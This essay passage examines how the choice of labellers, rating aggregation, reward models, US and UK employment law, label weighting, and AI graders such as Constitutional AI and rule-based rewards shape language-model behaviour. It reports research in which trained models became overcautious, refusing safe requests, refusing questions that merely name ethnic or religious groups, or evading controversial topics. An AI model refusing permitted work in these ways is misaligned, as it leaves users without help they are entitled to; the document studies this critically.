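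The researchers paired groups, such as women and men, and took an equal number of ratings from each. They used these ratings to fine-tune seven models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model from preference pairs without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, then scored the fine-tuned models' answers.

| Feedback compared | Quality scored | Average difference |
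|---|---|---|
| Women's minus men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals' minus conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black raters' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

The differences were statistically significant, at three to five percentage points, and were limited to the quality being rated. For example, women's toxicity ratings did not noticeably change a model's emotional awareness. This is the most direct evidence so far that the choice of labellers can change how a language model writes.

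The table does not show that feedback from White raters is better. In the original ratings, Black participants rated the same answers higher for emotional awareness than White participants did, so the two groups may have been judging different qualities. GPT-4o-mini's standard may not match either group's. To find out whether a model had learned what Black raters value, the researchers would need to ask other Black raters to judge its answers.

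Differences in strictness may also have contributed, because these participants rated one answer at a time instead of comparing two. If women rated fewer answers as problem-free, models could have learned from their ratings to avoid more kinds of answer, even if women and men ranked the answers identically.

The statistical significance also needs some care, because the seven models that showed similar differences all learned from the same participants. Their consistency makes it unlikely that the result was a quirk of one model, but it is weaker evidence that feedback from different women and men would produce the same gap. A useful check would be to split the women at random into two groups, train a model on each, and see how often the models differed by 0.035.

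Choices unrelated to the raters' identities made a larger difference. Ali and colleagues also trained models on everybody's toxicity ratings, combining the ratings in five ways. At least two people had rated each answer, with an average of about three.

| How the researchers combined the ratings | Change in toxicity compared with no fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Kept them all | −0.242 |
| Averaged them | −0.229 |
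| Took the majority's | −0.158 |
| Took the first rater's | −0.146 |
| Kept only unanimous answers | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information about safety. Another explanation, though at most a partial one, is the amount of data. Raters disagreed on about 85% of the answers, so requiring unanimity would have left only around 260 of 1,761. But averaging worked much better than taking the first rater's rating, even though both leave one rating per answer. An average is less noisy than a single opinion, and it preserves some of a minority's objection. If two people give an answer 1 for toxicity and a third gives it 5, the majority's rating is 1, but the average rounds to 2.

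Using only the first rater's label most closely matches what OpenAI did for most InstructGPT comparisons, and it achieved about 60% of the reduction that came from keeping every rater's label. This comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because a developer that pays for one label per item can afford to label about three times as many items.

The rating scale and training method also affected the results. Toxicity fell by 0.242 in models trained on five-point ratings, compared with 0.198 when the ratings were converted to yes or no. When models learned both qualities at once, toxicity fell by 0.159 with DPO but only 0.020 with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. A developer could therefore lose more through its training method than it gained by recruiting a carefully balanced team.

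Training a model for a group also does not guarantee that it will represent them. *Population Fidelity* (2026) measured how fine-tuning for German and Mexican culture changed the match between models' answers and those of demographic subgroups. German fine-tuning improved the match in 42.5% of 1,440 comparisons and worsened it in 49.7%. Mexican fine-tuning improved it in 40.8% and worsened it in 48.5%. Even within Germany, the German version gave a better match on happiness in only 18 of 48 comparisons. The study compared models before and after cultural fine-tuning, not two pools of labellers.

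### Whose opinions reward models match

Other researchers study whose opinions finished models resemble. Santurkar and colleagues introduced a widely used measure in 2023, based on American opinion surveys. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) adapted it to seven open reward models.

Elle gave each reward model a survey question with one of the possible answers, recorded the score, and repeated this for every answer. She then converted the scores into percentages, as though the reward model were a population of respondents, and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The measure of alignment is

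$$\text{alignment} = \text{average over questions of } \left(1 - \frac{\text{distance between the two sets of answers}}{\text{largest possible distance}}\right)$$

For answers on a scale, the distance depends on how many respondents would have to change their answer, and by how many steps, to make the two sets match. A score of 1 means the two sets already match.

The overall level of alignment depended more on which reward model Elle tested than on which group she compared it with. On the PRISM dataset of chatbot ratings, the reward models' alignment with all respondents ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. But the order of the groups by alignment tended to be similar across reward models. On the survey questions, the average correlation between the models' rankings was 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation was 0.91 for income groups, 0.30 for ethnic groups and only 0.05 for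 citizenship.

The reward models most closely matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. They also matched people earning under $30,000 well, but matched certain religious groups and people with more extreme political views poorly. There was no evidence that adding instructions to the prompts steered the models away from their biases.

The reward model's alignment with Southerners may reflect how divided Southerners are among themselves, which is a simpler explanation than Southerners having labelled the data. Suppose a question has three answers on a scale, and a reward model gives each a third. One group splits 40%, 30% and 30%, while another splits 90%, 10% and 0%. The reward model's alignment is 0.95 with the first group and 0.55 with the second. A reward model whose scores differ little will match the most divided groups best. That could also explain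 why people with extreme views, who presumably agree with one another more, ranked so low.

Elle did not vary who labelled the data, so the correlations she found can't show that labellers caused the pattern. Three of the seven reward models also came from one project, OpenAssistant, which may have made the rankings more consistent than they would be across unrelated models.

### What a model brings from pretraining

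Every reward model starts as a language model already trained on a huge amount of text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared reward models built on Meta's Llama with ones built on Google's Gemma and found that they favoured different values. It traced these differences to the probabilities that the original language models gave to words before any preference training.

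They then trained their own reward models from both starting models, controlling for the source and quantity of preference data, and the differences appeared again. This reversed the design of the experiments with rater pools by keeping the labels the same and changing the starting model, so the labellers could not have caused the differences.

Pretraining also affects the model that writes the responses. In the formula for the best response to a reward model, a response's score scales the probability that the starting model gave it. If the model advising the 24-year-old began with a 1% chance of writing X and a 99% chance of writing Y, the first pool's 55% preference for X would raise X's share to only 7%. A user who saw the chatbot nearly always recommend talking to an aunt might wrongly conclude that its labellers nearly always preferred that advice.

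For this reason, outsiders can't infer who a model's labellers were from its opinions alone. They would also need to know at least which outputs the model favoured before training and what the training was meant to teach it.

### Length and style

Training on labellers' preferences may also change a model in ways that have little to do with their values. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that people consistently preferred models fine-tuned on preferences, but these models' first replies were also 71 characters longer on average, and longer replies got higher ratings. When the researchers accounted for length, the fine-tuned models' advantage shrank substantially. Of the other qualities they measured, specificity most strongly predicted a high rating.

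If two labeller pools produce different models, the first explanation to rule out is that one pool preferred longer answers. A longer reply has more room for sympathy, so it could seem more emotionally aware even if both pools had the same idea of what sympathy is.

Small-scale fine-tuning may transmit style particularly well. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) divided preference data into categories by the quality that people had rewarded and trained models on each category separately. Training on the category in which people preferred concise answers cut response length by 60%. But only about 40% of the categories produced a significant improvement in the rewarded quality.

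The researchers suggest that their method, LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters, is better for teaching a model style than facts. Ali and colleagues also used LoRA. If the suggestion is right, a model trained this way could learn a nurse's preference for gentle wording more easily than her knowledge of which doses are dangerous, and experiments that use LoRA may understate what labellers with specialist knowledge could contribute.

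### Instructions, prompts and two bad answers

In Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which answer counts as preferred depends on what the developer asked labellers to do. Workers chose the more helpful answer in the helpful part, and that answer is the preferred one, but in the harmless part they marked the more harmful answer, so the other one is preferred.

Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each part and another on both. They then gave the reward models pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. Each pair contained one safe response and one harmful response.

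| Training data | Preferred the harmful response | Agreed with labellers about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful part | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmless part | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The reward model trained on the harmless part rarely favoured a harmful response, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The two parts differ in their prompts as well as their instructions, so the instructions may not account for the whole gap. Both parts came from Anthropic's own labelling project, so differences this large can arise without any attempt to recruit different kinds of people.

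When the two parts of the data are mixed, the reward model's input doesn't include the instruction each worker was given. The model therefore cannot distinguish responses preferred for answering the question from those preferred for refusing to. It learns a compromise and can score a detailed harmful answer above a refusal.

*Beyond the Safety Bundle* examined a random 10% of the responses that workers had preferred in the harmless part, about 4,200 conversations. It found that 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the model refused for a good reason or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were unhelpful, for example because the model had misunderstood or repeated the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and workers had preferred them only because the alternative was worse.

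When both responses in a pair are harmful, the dataset can record a harmful one as preferred even if the labeller did nothing wrong, and hiring more sensitive labellers would not change that. For example, if one response explains how to steal a car and the other explains how to steal it and frighten the owner, a labeller with excellent judgment will reject the second. The dataset then records the first as the preferred answer, just as it would record a polite refusal.

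To see what models learned from this, the researchers took three older models with little or no safety training and trained each on the helpful part alone, on the full dataset, and on a filtered version without prompts that mentioned any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "gay". The table shows how often each model refused safe and unsafe requests.

| Model | Training data | Refused safe requests | Refused unsafe requests |
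|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Helpful part | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 Large | Full | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| GPT-2 Large | Filtered | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpful part | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Full | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Filtered | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpful part | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| OPT 2.7B | Full | 26.0% | 62.5% |
| OPT 2.7B | Filtered | 21.4% | 59.3% |

Training on the harmless part of the dataset made every model refuse far more unsafe requests, as intended. But the researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", and some of these came from models that had begun to apologise for not understanding. "Sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's responses after training on the full dataset, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpful part. The models seem to have learned to give muddled replies because workers had often preferred them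 to nasty ones.

The models also learned from the subjects workers raised. "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmless part, where people were trying to provoke the model, while "old" and "young" appeared more often in the helpful part. When the researchers inserted different identity terms into the same safe questions about discrimination, GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of those about African Americans and 88% of those about Hispanic people, but only 20% of those with the word "older".

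Removing prompts with identity terms from the training data reduced refusals for nearly all the terms. It also left less data to train on and made the models slightly less likely to refuse unsafe requests, so weaker safety training in general may explain part of the reduction. Still, the pattern suggests that the models had learned to treat a group's name as a sign of danger.

In this dataset, the effect of the prompts is hard to separate from the effect of the labellers, because the same workers wrote the prompts and judged the responses. A worker asked to provoke a racist answer will naturally mention a race. Even if she judges the responses perfectly, a model trained on her work could refuse to help an African American student who asks how to report discrimination.

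## Ways to include different groups when hiring by demographic is barred

A developer that wants Catholics, Black Americans or pensioners among its labellers might try to hire people from those groups. OpenAI's researchers did not do this for InstructGPT, citing legal reasons they did not specify. At least two American statutes could have been the concern, and they cover different workers.

### Employees, contractors and race

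Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces it against private employers. The EEOC's *What To Do If You Experience Discrimination Related to DEI at Work* treats quotas and any other "balancing" of a workforce by race or sex as unlawful, whichever group they disadvantage.

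A mixed team might well label better, but the EEOC would not accept that as a defence for hiring by race. The law firm Seyfarth quotes the EEOC's position that neither it nor the Supreme Court has ever accepted a general business interest in diversity, including operational benefits, as a reason for race-motivated employment decisions. Title VII lets an employer hire by religion, sex or national origin when the job genuinely requires it, but it has no such exception for race or colour.

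Title VII protects employees and job applicants, but many labellers are contractors. Maria Wortham, an African American insurance agent, sued the company whose policies she sold. In *Wortham v. American Family Insurance Group* (2004), the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected her Title VII claim because she was an independent contractor. It held that she could still sue for race discrimination under a much older law, Section 1981, but she lost that claim too, for lack of evidence. The Third Circuit followed three other appeals courts in allowing Section 1981 claims by independent contractors, according to Lorman's *3rd Circuit* (2009), a legal news article.

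Section 1981 of the U.S. Code's *Title 42*, which began as part of the Civil Rights Act of 1866, gives everyone within the country's jurisdiction the same right to "make and enforce contracts" as white citizens have. The Congressional Research Service's *42 U.S.C. § 1981's Contract Clause* (2023) explains that the law binds private companies of any size and that white people can sue under it too. A claimant must prove that the discrimination was intentional and that they would not have been injured but for their race. A written racial quota would give anyone it excluded much of that proof.

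The law firm Zuckerman Law notes that Section 1981 covers only race and ethnicity. These two statutes therefore do not bar quotas by age or sex for genuine contractors, although state or city laws may.

British law is somewhat more permissive. The Equality Act 2010 protects anyone who contracts to do work personally, which includes many freelancers. But it lets an employer require a particular ethnicity, sex or religion if the work calls for it and the requirement is a proportionate means to a legitimate aim. A company could argue that judging jokes about Somalis is such work, though a tribunal might disagree.

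### What remains unsettled for labelling

In the United States, the first uncertainty is whether a given labeller is legally a contractor. The agreement Wortham signed called her one, but the court also considered that she rented her own office, hired her own assistants, earned only commission and worked without daily supervision. A labeller resembles a contractor in that she works from her own home and usually gets no benefits, but she may also follow detailed instructions, have her screen monitored and lose the work for labelling too slowly, which all make her look more like an employee.

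A developer that ordered "30% Black labellers" from a vendor could be liable for discrimination along with the vendor. The EEOC's *Enforcement Guidance* on staffing firms allows for cases in which both the firm and its client have discriminated. In a passage reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, the EEOC explains that most staffing-firm workers count as employees because the firm or the client has the right to control how they work.

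It is also unclear how far courts will extend Section 1981 beyond ordinary work. In June 2024, a divided panel of the Eleventh Circuit ruled that an Atlanta fund probably broke the law by offering $20,000 grants only to businesses owned by Black women. Patterson Belknap's *Fearless Fund Decision May Impact Race-Based Grantmaking* (2024) notes that the ruling is binding only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia. Still, if a grant contest can count as a contract, paid labelling very probably can too.

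Research panels nevertheless often have demographic quotas. Survey researchers set them because respondents give their own opinions, so their demographic group is part of what the study measures. That makes quotas useful but doesn't exempt them from the law. They may persist because few people would sue over one study. Someone turned away because an hour-long survey is full loses about £10, much less than someone refused a labelling job lasting months, and can join another survey the same afternoon. Many panels also recruit outside the United States, where other laws apply.

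### Recruiting by language, country or experience

A developer can hire for the skills the work requires. If it needs labels on Hindi conversations, it can advertise in Hindi, test candidates' Hindi and hire whoever does best. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* recruited people in five countries for its *Community Alignment* dataset, and 66% of the dataset's comparisons are in languages other than English. The extra costs include translators and staff who can check the work in each language.

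Recruiting people from a country does not produce a cross-section of its population. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited English speakers through Prolific, a site where people take part in paid studies. Outside the UK and the US, the site's workers were mostly in Europe and North America, so the researchers set up 33 separate national studies to get a similar number of participants from each region of the world. The participants were born in 75 countries, but the sample was still disproportionately White, Western and educated. People in the same country also differ so much in what they find offensive that ten labellers from Brazil may not include anyone with the view the developer was missing.

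Experience can be closer than demographics to what the developer needs. A developer could ask for people who have worked in a refugee centre, then test them on remarks that refugees have already rated. But a requirement like this can draw suspicion if it looks like a disguised preference for an ethnic group.

In July 2025, the Department of Justice's *Guidance for Recipients of Federal Funding Regarding Unlawful Discrimination* (2025) warned universities and other funded bodies about substitutes for demographic criteria. Foley & Lardner's *DOJ Issues Additional Guidance Concerning Unlawful Discrimination to Recipients of Federal Funding* (2025) lists "cultural competence", "lived experience" and "geographic targeting" among the department's examples. The department considers these criteria unlawful if they are intended to favour or disadvantage people by race or another protected characteristic.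 Another law firm, Pillsbury, says this arguably goes further than earlier readings of the law.

The memo concerns organisations with federal funding and is the government's interpretation, not a court's. OpenAI's question about which cultural groups candidates felt able to judge for is close to a test of cultural competence. A developer would be in a better position if it could show that candidates' answers predicted how well they did the work, and that it hired anyone who answered well, whatever their background.

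### Surveys after hiring and judging for other groups

A voluntary survey after hiring costs very little, but it can only describe the team unless it links each person's answers to their labels. Kirk and colleagues made this link with pseudonymous identifiers, so a researcher can compare the ratings of religious and nonreligious people without knowing anyone's name. Participants described their ethnicity and religion in their own words and could decline to answer any demographic question. The researchers sorted these descriptions into categories by hand.

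Labellers may be less willing to disclose their religion to a company that can dismiss them than to a university. If only half of them answer, the developer will not know whether the other half includes any Muslims. And if it learns that the team has none, it cannot reserve the next three places for Muslims without raising the original legal question. It can instead advertise more widely, for example through community newspapers, and hire the best applicants.

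The developer could also ask its existing labellers to predict how Muslims would react, which requires no selection by religion. But outsiders' predictions can agree with each other and still be wrong, so the developer needs answers from a sample of Muslims to check them against, and may find that it could have used those answers instead. Predictions make more sense when there are too many items for the sample to rate, for example when it can rate only 500 of 50,000.

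### Several labels for each item

Collecting five labels per item instead of one shows how labellers split, at about five times the price. But extra labels help a small group only if some of them come from its members. If 5% of labellers belong to a group and the developer assigns items at random, the chance that five labels include at least one member's is

$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 0.23$$

If a group makes up 5% of labelers and items are assigned at random, an item with ten labels has a 40% chance of getting at least one from that group. Reaching 90% takes 45 labels. Collecting many labels only on the items likely to divide people, and one on each of the rest, costs less than collecting many on every item.

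*Community Alignment* has at least ten labellers for 2,582 of its prompts. Labellers explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. An explanation can show, for example, that a labeller objected to a reply's assumptions about marriage, which a majority vote alone would not reveal.

### What the recruited panels found

PRISM is the best-documented attempt to collect preference data from a designed sample. Its 1,500 participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models at the end of 2023. Participants chose their own topics, but the researchers asked them to have some conversations about their values and some about controversial topics. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a sliding scale. At £9 an hour for an average of 70 minutes each, paying the participants would have cost about £15,750, excluding fees and staff.

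For the UK and the US, the researchers recruited samples of 300 people matched to census figures for age, gender and ethnicity. The results were still somewhat skewed, which the researchers could only partly correct.

They then used the ratings to test how much the choice of people matters. In one experiment, they drew a group from the US sample, picked the model that group rated highest on average, and measured how well that model suited everyone else. They repeated this many times with different kinds of groups.

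Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that served the population badly. Groups of 100 men generally chose worse for the population than mixed groups of 100. Groups of 100 White people seemed to choose slightly better than representative groups on average across the whole population, but to leave people who were not White worse off. This loss didn't show in the average because most of the sample was White.

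No model came close to satisfying everyone. When an answer from the most popular model in the US sample was among the four options, people rated it highest only 45% of the time. The experiment involved choosing between finished models, so it does not show how much models trained on different groups' ratings would differ.

*Community Alignment* is larger, with 233,319 comparisons. Its researchers built subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity in all five countries, and these include 2,215 of the 3,603 labellers. Choosing a balanced subset after the work is finished is legally attractive because nobody loses paid work as a result, but the developer pays for labels that it then leaves out.

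The same researchers found that language models' answers vary less than people's preferences, a problem that recruitment can't solve. They had the polling company YouGov ask 15,000 people in the five countries to choose between responses written to reflect different values. In every country, people varied widely, from traditional to secular and from valuing security to valuing self-expression. The researchers gave the same prompts to 21 language models. In English, the models nearly always gave secular answers that favoured self-expression, which matched only 41% of people's preferences.

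Labellers can only choose from the responses the developer shows them. If a devout widow asks for comfort and gets four secular condolences, the developer can't learn from her choice that she wanted a religious one. In one study, on average, only 15% of sets of four responses from the same model included a traditional response. When the researchers asked a model to write four responses "that represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%.

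The researchers also tested whether models could learn from the more varied responses. They reused PRISM's prompts and trained Llama models to favour one kind of value at a time. Models trained on PRISM's original responses expressed that value better than untrained models little more often than chance. Models trained on the varied responses did so roughly 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o both chose the preferred responses and judged the results, so the experiment shows how much the choice of responses matters, but not how well models learn from actual labellers.

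*PLURAL* (2026), which presents another international preference dataset, criticises PRISM for its Western sample and lack of value diversity. The criticism about value diversity relies on *Cultivating Pluralism*, so it isn't independent confirmation.

### Giving some labels more weight

If a developer can't choose who labels, it can still choose how much each label counts. The usual weight is

$$w = \frac{\text{group's target share}}{\text{group's share of the labels}}$$

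For example, 1,000 labellers judge whether a chatbot's joke about a saint is insulting. Forty of them (4%) are Catholic, compared with 20% of the chatbot's users. Of the Catholics, 70% object, and of the others, 30% do. The unweighted total is 31.6%. To match the users, each Catholic's label gets a weight of 0.20/0.04 = 5, and everyone else's gets 0.80/0.96 ≈ 0.83. The weighted total is

$$0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.38$$

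If the developer removes jokes that more than a third of people object to, weighting changes its decision. When training a reward model, the developer would multiply the penalty for each comparison by the labeller's weight.

The disadvantage is that a fifth of the result now depends on 40 people. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{1000^2}{960 \times 0.833^2 + 40 \times 5^2} \approx 600$$

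The variance is about two-thirds higher than with equal weights, so 1,000 weighted labels are only as precise as 600 unweighted ones. The margin of error grows from 2.8 to 3.7 percentage points, which still leaves the total above a third.

With ten Catholics instead of 40, each would need a weight of 20. The effective sample size would fall to about 215 and the margin of error would grow to 6.1 points, too wide to tell whether a third of users would object. If one Catholic clicked the wrong button, the total would change by two points.

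Real labelling projects are often worse off than this, because a few people supply many labels each. If two Catholics produced 40 labels on similar jokes, the developer would still have only two people's opinions, and giving those labels five times the weight wouldn't show what other Catholics think. Developers sometimes cap the weights for this reason, which makes the result represent the group less fully but depend less on a few people.

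### Juries of predicted labellers

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) keep labellers' judgments separate until after training. They train a model to predict how each labeller in a dataset would label a new text. The developer then decides the make-up of a jury, for example by giving four of 12 seats to Muslims. The system fills each seat with a randomly chosen labeller who fits the description, predicts each juror's rating and averages the ratings. It repeats this many times and reports the median of the averages.

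If the model predicts that Muslims would rate a joke about a mosque 3 for toxicity and that others would rate it 1.5, a jury with two Muslims gives it 1.75 and a jury with six gives it 2.25. The developer can see how the verdict depends on who is on the jury, and can use different juries for jokes about mosques and jokes about farmers. The developer chooses the juries after the labellers have finished, so the choice doesn't affect who gets the labelling work.

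But if the dataset has only three Muslim labellers, the system can only fill six seats by copying those three, with whatever mistakes it makes in predicting them. It also needs information about each labeller's background and enough of her labels to learn her habits. Gordon and colleagues designed the method for classifiers, so to use it on a chatbot, a developer would have to predict which of two responses each labeller would prefer.

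Coyne quotes their finding that a toxicity classifier scores lower when the evaluation properly accounts for labels from groups outside the majority. They regard the lower score as a sign that no classifier can please everyone, but a developer comparing products might see only the lower score.

### Training for the worst-served group

A different approach is to let the training process set the weights. Coyne describes a method by Ramesh and colleagues (2024) that gives priority to whichever groups the model has so far served worst, as measured by their accumulated penalties. In a simple version of this idea, the developer calculates the average penalty for each group's labels, gives more weight to the group with the highest, trains a little further and repeats. The aim is to make the largest group penalty as small as possible:

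$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ L_g(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers and *L*_g for the average penalty on group *g*'s labels.

Groups A and B chose the firm advice to the woman moving in with her boyfriend 60% and 10% of the time, respectively. With 90% of the labels from A, ordinary training predicts 55%, which produces a penalty of 0.68 for A and 0.78 for B. Training for the worst-served group moves the prediction to 50%, where both penalties are 0.69. The prediction would be 50% whatever each group's share of the labels, so a small group is no longer served worse merely because it is small.

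The model can serve one group worse than the other even when their penalties are equal. Group A is so divided that no prediction could reduce its penalty below 0.67, while B's could fall to 0.33. At 50%, A's penalty is close to its minimum, but B's is well above its own. If the developer measured each group's penalty against that group's minimum, the prediction would move to about 33%, and the reward model would favour tact.

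Careless labels can also distort training with this method. If ten people from a small group click at random, their penalty can't fall much, and training may keep giving them more weight to try to reduce it. Ramesh and colleagues promise "equitable performance across all groups", but the developer still has to decide which groups to count and how to measure performance.

### Someone still has to choose the weights

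In the example of the joke about a saint, the developer matched the weights to its users, but it could have defended other choices. The table assumes that 6% of the country's population is Catholic and keeps the rule that the developer removes the joke if more than a third object.

| Basis for the weights | Catholics' share | People who object | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labellers as hired | 4% | 31.6% | Keep |
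| The country's population | 6% | 32.4% | Keep |
| The chatbot's users | 20% | 38% | Remove |
| Equal weight for Catholics and others | 50% | 50% | Remove |

No statistical method can show which row is right. Matching the users suits a company that wants to please its customers, but ignores people who never use the product and may still be harmed by its output. Equal weights protect Catholics, but would also protect any other group the developer counted separately, however small.

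On Coyne's accounts, group weights may be justified when labels serve as evidence or carry authority, but probably not when labellers only extend the designers' judgment. A developer could also let a public panel make the choice, as some developers have done with written rules, but it would first have to decide who sits on the panel.

Giving every label equal weight is still a decision about how much influence each group has. A group's influence is then proportional to the number of labels its members supplied, which depends on who saw the advertisement, passed the test and could afford to work for the pay.

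## AI graders and written rules in place of labellers

A developer can write down what it considers harmful and have a model apply that description, instead of deciding how much each labeller's sense of harm should count. In December 2022, Anthropic published *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which describes training an assistant to be harmless without human labels identifying harmful responses. OpenAI published a more detailed system of rules in 2024. Both methods are old by the standards of the field, but they show which judgments developers handed to models and which they left to people.

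### A model that compares responses

Anthropic started with a model trained only to be helpful, which would assist with almost anything. In one example, a user asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommended an app. The researchers then told the model to criticise its answer according to a written principle and to rewrite it. In the rewrite, the model called the plan an invasion of privacy and advised against it. The researchers repeated this four times per prompt, picking principles at random, and fine-tuned a fresh model on the rewritten answers.

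In the second stage, an AI grader took over the harm labeller's job. It used one of 16 principles to choose between two responses to a provocative prompt. One principle was to pick what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The grader gave each response a probability, which the researchers used as the label. If it gave response A 70%, the researchers trained the reward model to score A higher than the other response by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. This worked much better than labelling the chosen response 100% and the other 0%.

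The AI grader produced 182,831 comparisons about harm. Anthropic mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, and the rest of the training followed the usual RLHF process.

Bai and colleagues wanted to supervise models with less human effort and to change a model's objective without collecting new labels. They also wanted the model's principles to be visible, since people can read 16 principles but can't grasp the combined effect of tens of thousands of labels. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* adds that the public can debate such principles more easily than crowdworkers' choices.

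Anthropic's most specific complaint was that workers had rewarded evasive answers, so its earlier assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions. This was partly because Anthropic had told workers to judge only harm, and a refusal such as "I can't answer that" is harmless. For the new evaluations, it told workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. The workers judged the new model more harmless than one trained on human harm labels, but those labels were collected before the instructions changed. The result therefore doesn't show that an AI grader would do better than people given the new instructions.

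The researchers also ranked 438 pairs of responses themselves and tested graders on them. The largest models did almost as well as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human comparisons, especially when they reasoned before answering.

Written principles do not guarantee the behaviour they describe. Models that Anthropic trained for too long became harsh, or told people who had asked offensive questions that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". In February 2025, *C3AI* reported that researchers had yet to investigate how closely a model trained on a written constitution follows any specific principle in it.

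### Small questions with yes-or-no answers

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, objected that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the grader to decide what harm is. OpenAI wanted to control which requests a model refused and how it phrased the refusal. The researchers therefore broke the desired behaviour into propositions, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response contains judgmental language". A grader estimates the probability that each one is true, and the training process adds the results to the ordinary reward model's score:

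$$R_{\text{total}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

Here *p* is the prompt, *c* is the response, φᵢ is usually the probability of a proposition, and *w*ᵢ is its weight. In the invented example below, a user wants a text message that will trick a pensioner into revealing her bank code. The column headings show the weights.

| Response | Reward model | Apologises (+1) | Refuses (+2) | Judgmental (−1.5) | Complies (−3) | Total |
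|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief refusal | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 3.06 |
| Refusal that calls the user despicable | 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 1.64 |
| The message itself | 2.0 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.98 | −0.93 |

The reward model, trained only on helpfulness, scores the scam message highest, but adding the weighted propositions reverses the ranking. To set the weights, OpenAI's researchers had a model write four responses of known quality to each prompt. They then fitted the weights automatically so that, as far as possible, better responses scored at least one point higher than worse ones. The rules differ for other requests. A suicidal user should get a warm refusal that acknowledges their distress, and someone who wants help classifying hateful text should get an answer.

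Mu and colleagues argue for using a grader partly because human labels are expensive and quickly go out of date when a policy changes. They also found that labellers fill gaps in the instructions with their own assumptions. In one experiment, some labellers favoured replies about self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users elsewhere. A developer can fix all of a grader's labels at once by correcting its prompt, but may have to discard human labels and start again.

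The researchers compared three models. People on the team who knew the policy well judged the responses without knowing which model had written them.

| Training | Responses without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

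The F1 score is a kind of average (the harmonic mean) that weights both columns equally. The model with no safety training scores higher on F1 than the one trained on human safety labels, but a company that cared most about preventing dangerous answers would prefer the human labels.

Their main fault was excessive caution, much of it caused by how OpenAI had collected the data. The first model trained on them refused every safe request in the test. The instructions had asked for varied responses but had not specified how many should be needless refusals, so only a third of the safe requests came with a refusal that labellers had ranked low. The researchers added bad refusals from a list of about 50 and trained the model again, and the retrained model scored the 84.7% shown in the table. The original dataset could have taught the model to refuse even if the labellers had judged every response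 sensibly.

### Who chooses the grader and writes the rules

A developer that uses a grader still has to select one. Mu and colleagues tuned their grader's prompts on 518 responses labelled by researchers. The smallest model they tried judged about 44% of the propositions about those responses correctly, and the largest about 94%. They chose a grader with no safety training because it was more precise at recognising disallowed content. This process resembles OpenAI's screening test for InstructGPT, which also used researchers' labels as the standard, but here the candidates were models.

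The choice of grader also matters more because a single AI grader can supply every harm label. If one worker doesn't recognise an insult about caste, others might, but an AI grader that misses it will probably miss it each time, so its labels will look consistent despite the error.

Others choose the rules before the grader applies them. Mu and colleagues assume that "relevant stakeholders" have already agreed on a policy, and don't cover that process in their paper. Bai and colleagues say they chose their principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way for research, and think a larger group should rewrite them. Coyne argues that the designers' preferences enter Constitutional AI through the principles, but that much of the principles' meaning comes from the grader's training text. For example, a designer may write that responses should be respectful, but whether "a normal life" counts as disrespectful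 to a deaf child depends on the grader.

People also did other parts of the work. For Constitutional AI, they wrote 42,496 of the provocative prompts and made more than 18,000 comparisons to evaluate the finished models. At OpenAI, researchers labelled the grader's examples, sorted 1,338 test prompts by the response each should get, and judged the final answers. Staff whose main qualification was knowing the policy thus made some of the judgments that contractors had made for InstructGPT.

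Mu and colleagues expect explicit rules to work less well for subjective tasks, such as writing a good essay, and suggest combining them with human preferences. Human labels sometimes differed from OpenAI's automatic system even on which requests are safe, matching it on 85% of the prompts it marked as ones to answer.

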